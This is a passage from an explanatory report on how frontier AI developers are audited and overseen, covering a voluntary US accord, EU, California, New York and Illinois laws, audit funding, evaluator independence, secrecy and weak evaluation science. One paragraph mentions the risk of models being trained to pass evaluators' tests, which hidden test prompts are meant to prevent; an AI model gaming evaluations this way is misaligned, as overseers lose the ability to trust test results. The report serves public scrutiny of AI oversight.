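The third layer matters most for verification because an auditor checking whether a company's monitoring works has to examine the monitoring itself, not just test its models. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that it provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. The accord also doesn't settle what the auditor may see or publish, so a signatory could comply with a short private review.

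Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, also sees a major loophole in the accord. She asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because the accord doesn't require anyone to approve auditors.

Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access in October, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting it. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027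 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

Outsiders can check whether companies meet these dates. If a company has not named an auditor by early January, for example, a journalist can ask why. The auditor's contract will be more informative than its name, though, because the contract determines whether the auditor can report that the company skipped a test.

### Duties to publish, to be truthful and to be audited

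Several practices that began as voluntary commitments are now legal duties for the largest developers, but the laws differ in what they require. Of the duties to publish documents, be truthful and undergo audits, only the last requires an outsider to check the company's work. A duty to be truthful lets authorities punish a company for false statements, but someone has to discover them first.

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on information that companies give to regulators. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate and adversarially test it, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The testing in our example is therefore a legal duty in the EU for those models.

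The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission false or misleading information. The Act does not require a regular outside audit, and the public may never see the documents the Commission receives.

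California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

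SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company wrote in its framework that it tests every major model before release, knowingly skipped one, and still claimed to follow the framework. But the company could argue that the model was not "major". California does not require an audit, so the attorney general would probably learn of the skipped test from an employee or an incident.

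New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would face a maximum fine of $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A state case could still do more damage than the fine itself, because the company might have to hand over records that customers, investors and other regulators would want to see.

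From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

A compliance audit compares what a company does with what the rules require. It could confirm that a company tested every model it had promised to test, but a company that promised less would find it easier to pass. Readers will see only a summary of the audit, so they should check whether it states how many releases the auditor examined and how many exceptions the auditor found.

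Ordinary consumer protection law can also apply to statements in voluntary reports, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The investigation could produce internal records that no voluntary report contains, though it is not a finding that anyone lied.

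### What audits cost, and who pays

Deep audits are expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. A small developer could not afford that much, which is a good argument for the $500 million threshold in Illinois. Expense is a weaker argument against auditing the largest companies, and some checks cost little. An auditor could test the claim in our example with a list of releases, the test logs for a sample of them and a few interviews.

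Deciding who should pay is harder. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on one client for much of its income has a reason to avoid upsetting that client, even if nobody asks it to change a finding.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the two companies already run a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and Accenture has an interest in keeping that business. Accenture would be a poor choice by the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators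 should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to grant it access, and that dependence can influence it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face and praised the access they eventually received. To their credit, they also acknowledged that their wish not to deter companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

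Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The two differ in that banks don't choose their examiners and cannot ask them to leave. A government could likewise assign auditors to AI companies from an approved list and pay them out of a levy on the industry. Companies could then no longer pick a friendly auditor, but the government would need enough expertise to decide who belongs on the list.

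### Secrecy

Companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. They have discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the main benefits of having the same evaluator visit several. Having an employee observe the evaluators could make other staff less willing to talk to them.

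Giving evaluators access to models also creates a security risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. The theft of model weights would be far more serious, and evaluators with deeper access will be more attractive targets, so their security should match the sensitivity of what they hold.

Some checks can protect both the developer and the evaluator. In a pilot at Google DeepMind, the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not train its models to pass. MINT Research reports that Google's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Secrecy is hardly an obstacle in our example, because an auditor could publish the number of models released, the number tested beforehand and the reasons for any exceptions without revealing how any of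 the models work.

### Immature standards

Researchers still can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more for systems of several agents than for single models.

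OpenAI has had a similar problem. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A test in which a model answers a question reveals little about what the model would do with several hours and access to other computers.

Without predicting a model's behaviour, auditors can check whether a company ran a test on the date it reported, whether it tested the version it released, and whether a manager overruled the result. Accountants and inspectors in other industries routinely check facts like these. Critics can reasonably worry that an audit would give the public false confidence while the science is this weak, and a certificate that a model is "safe" would have that effect. Laws and contracts could require the factual checks now and leave judgements about a model's safety to evaluators who explain how uncertain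 they are.
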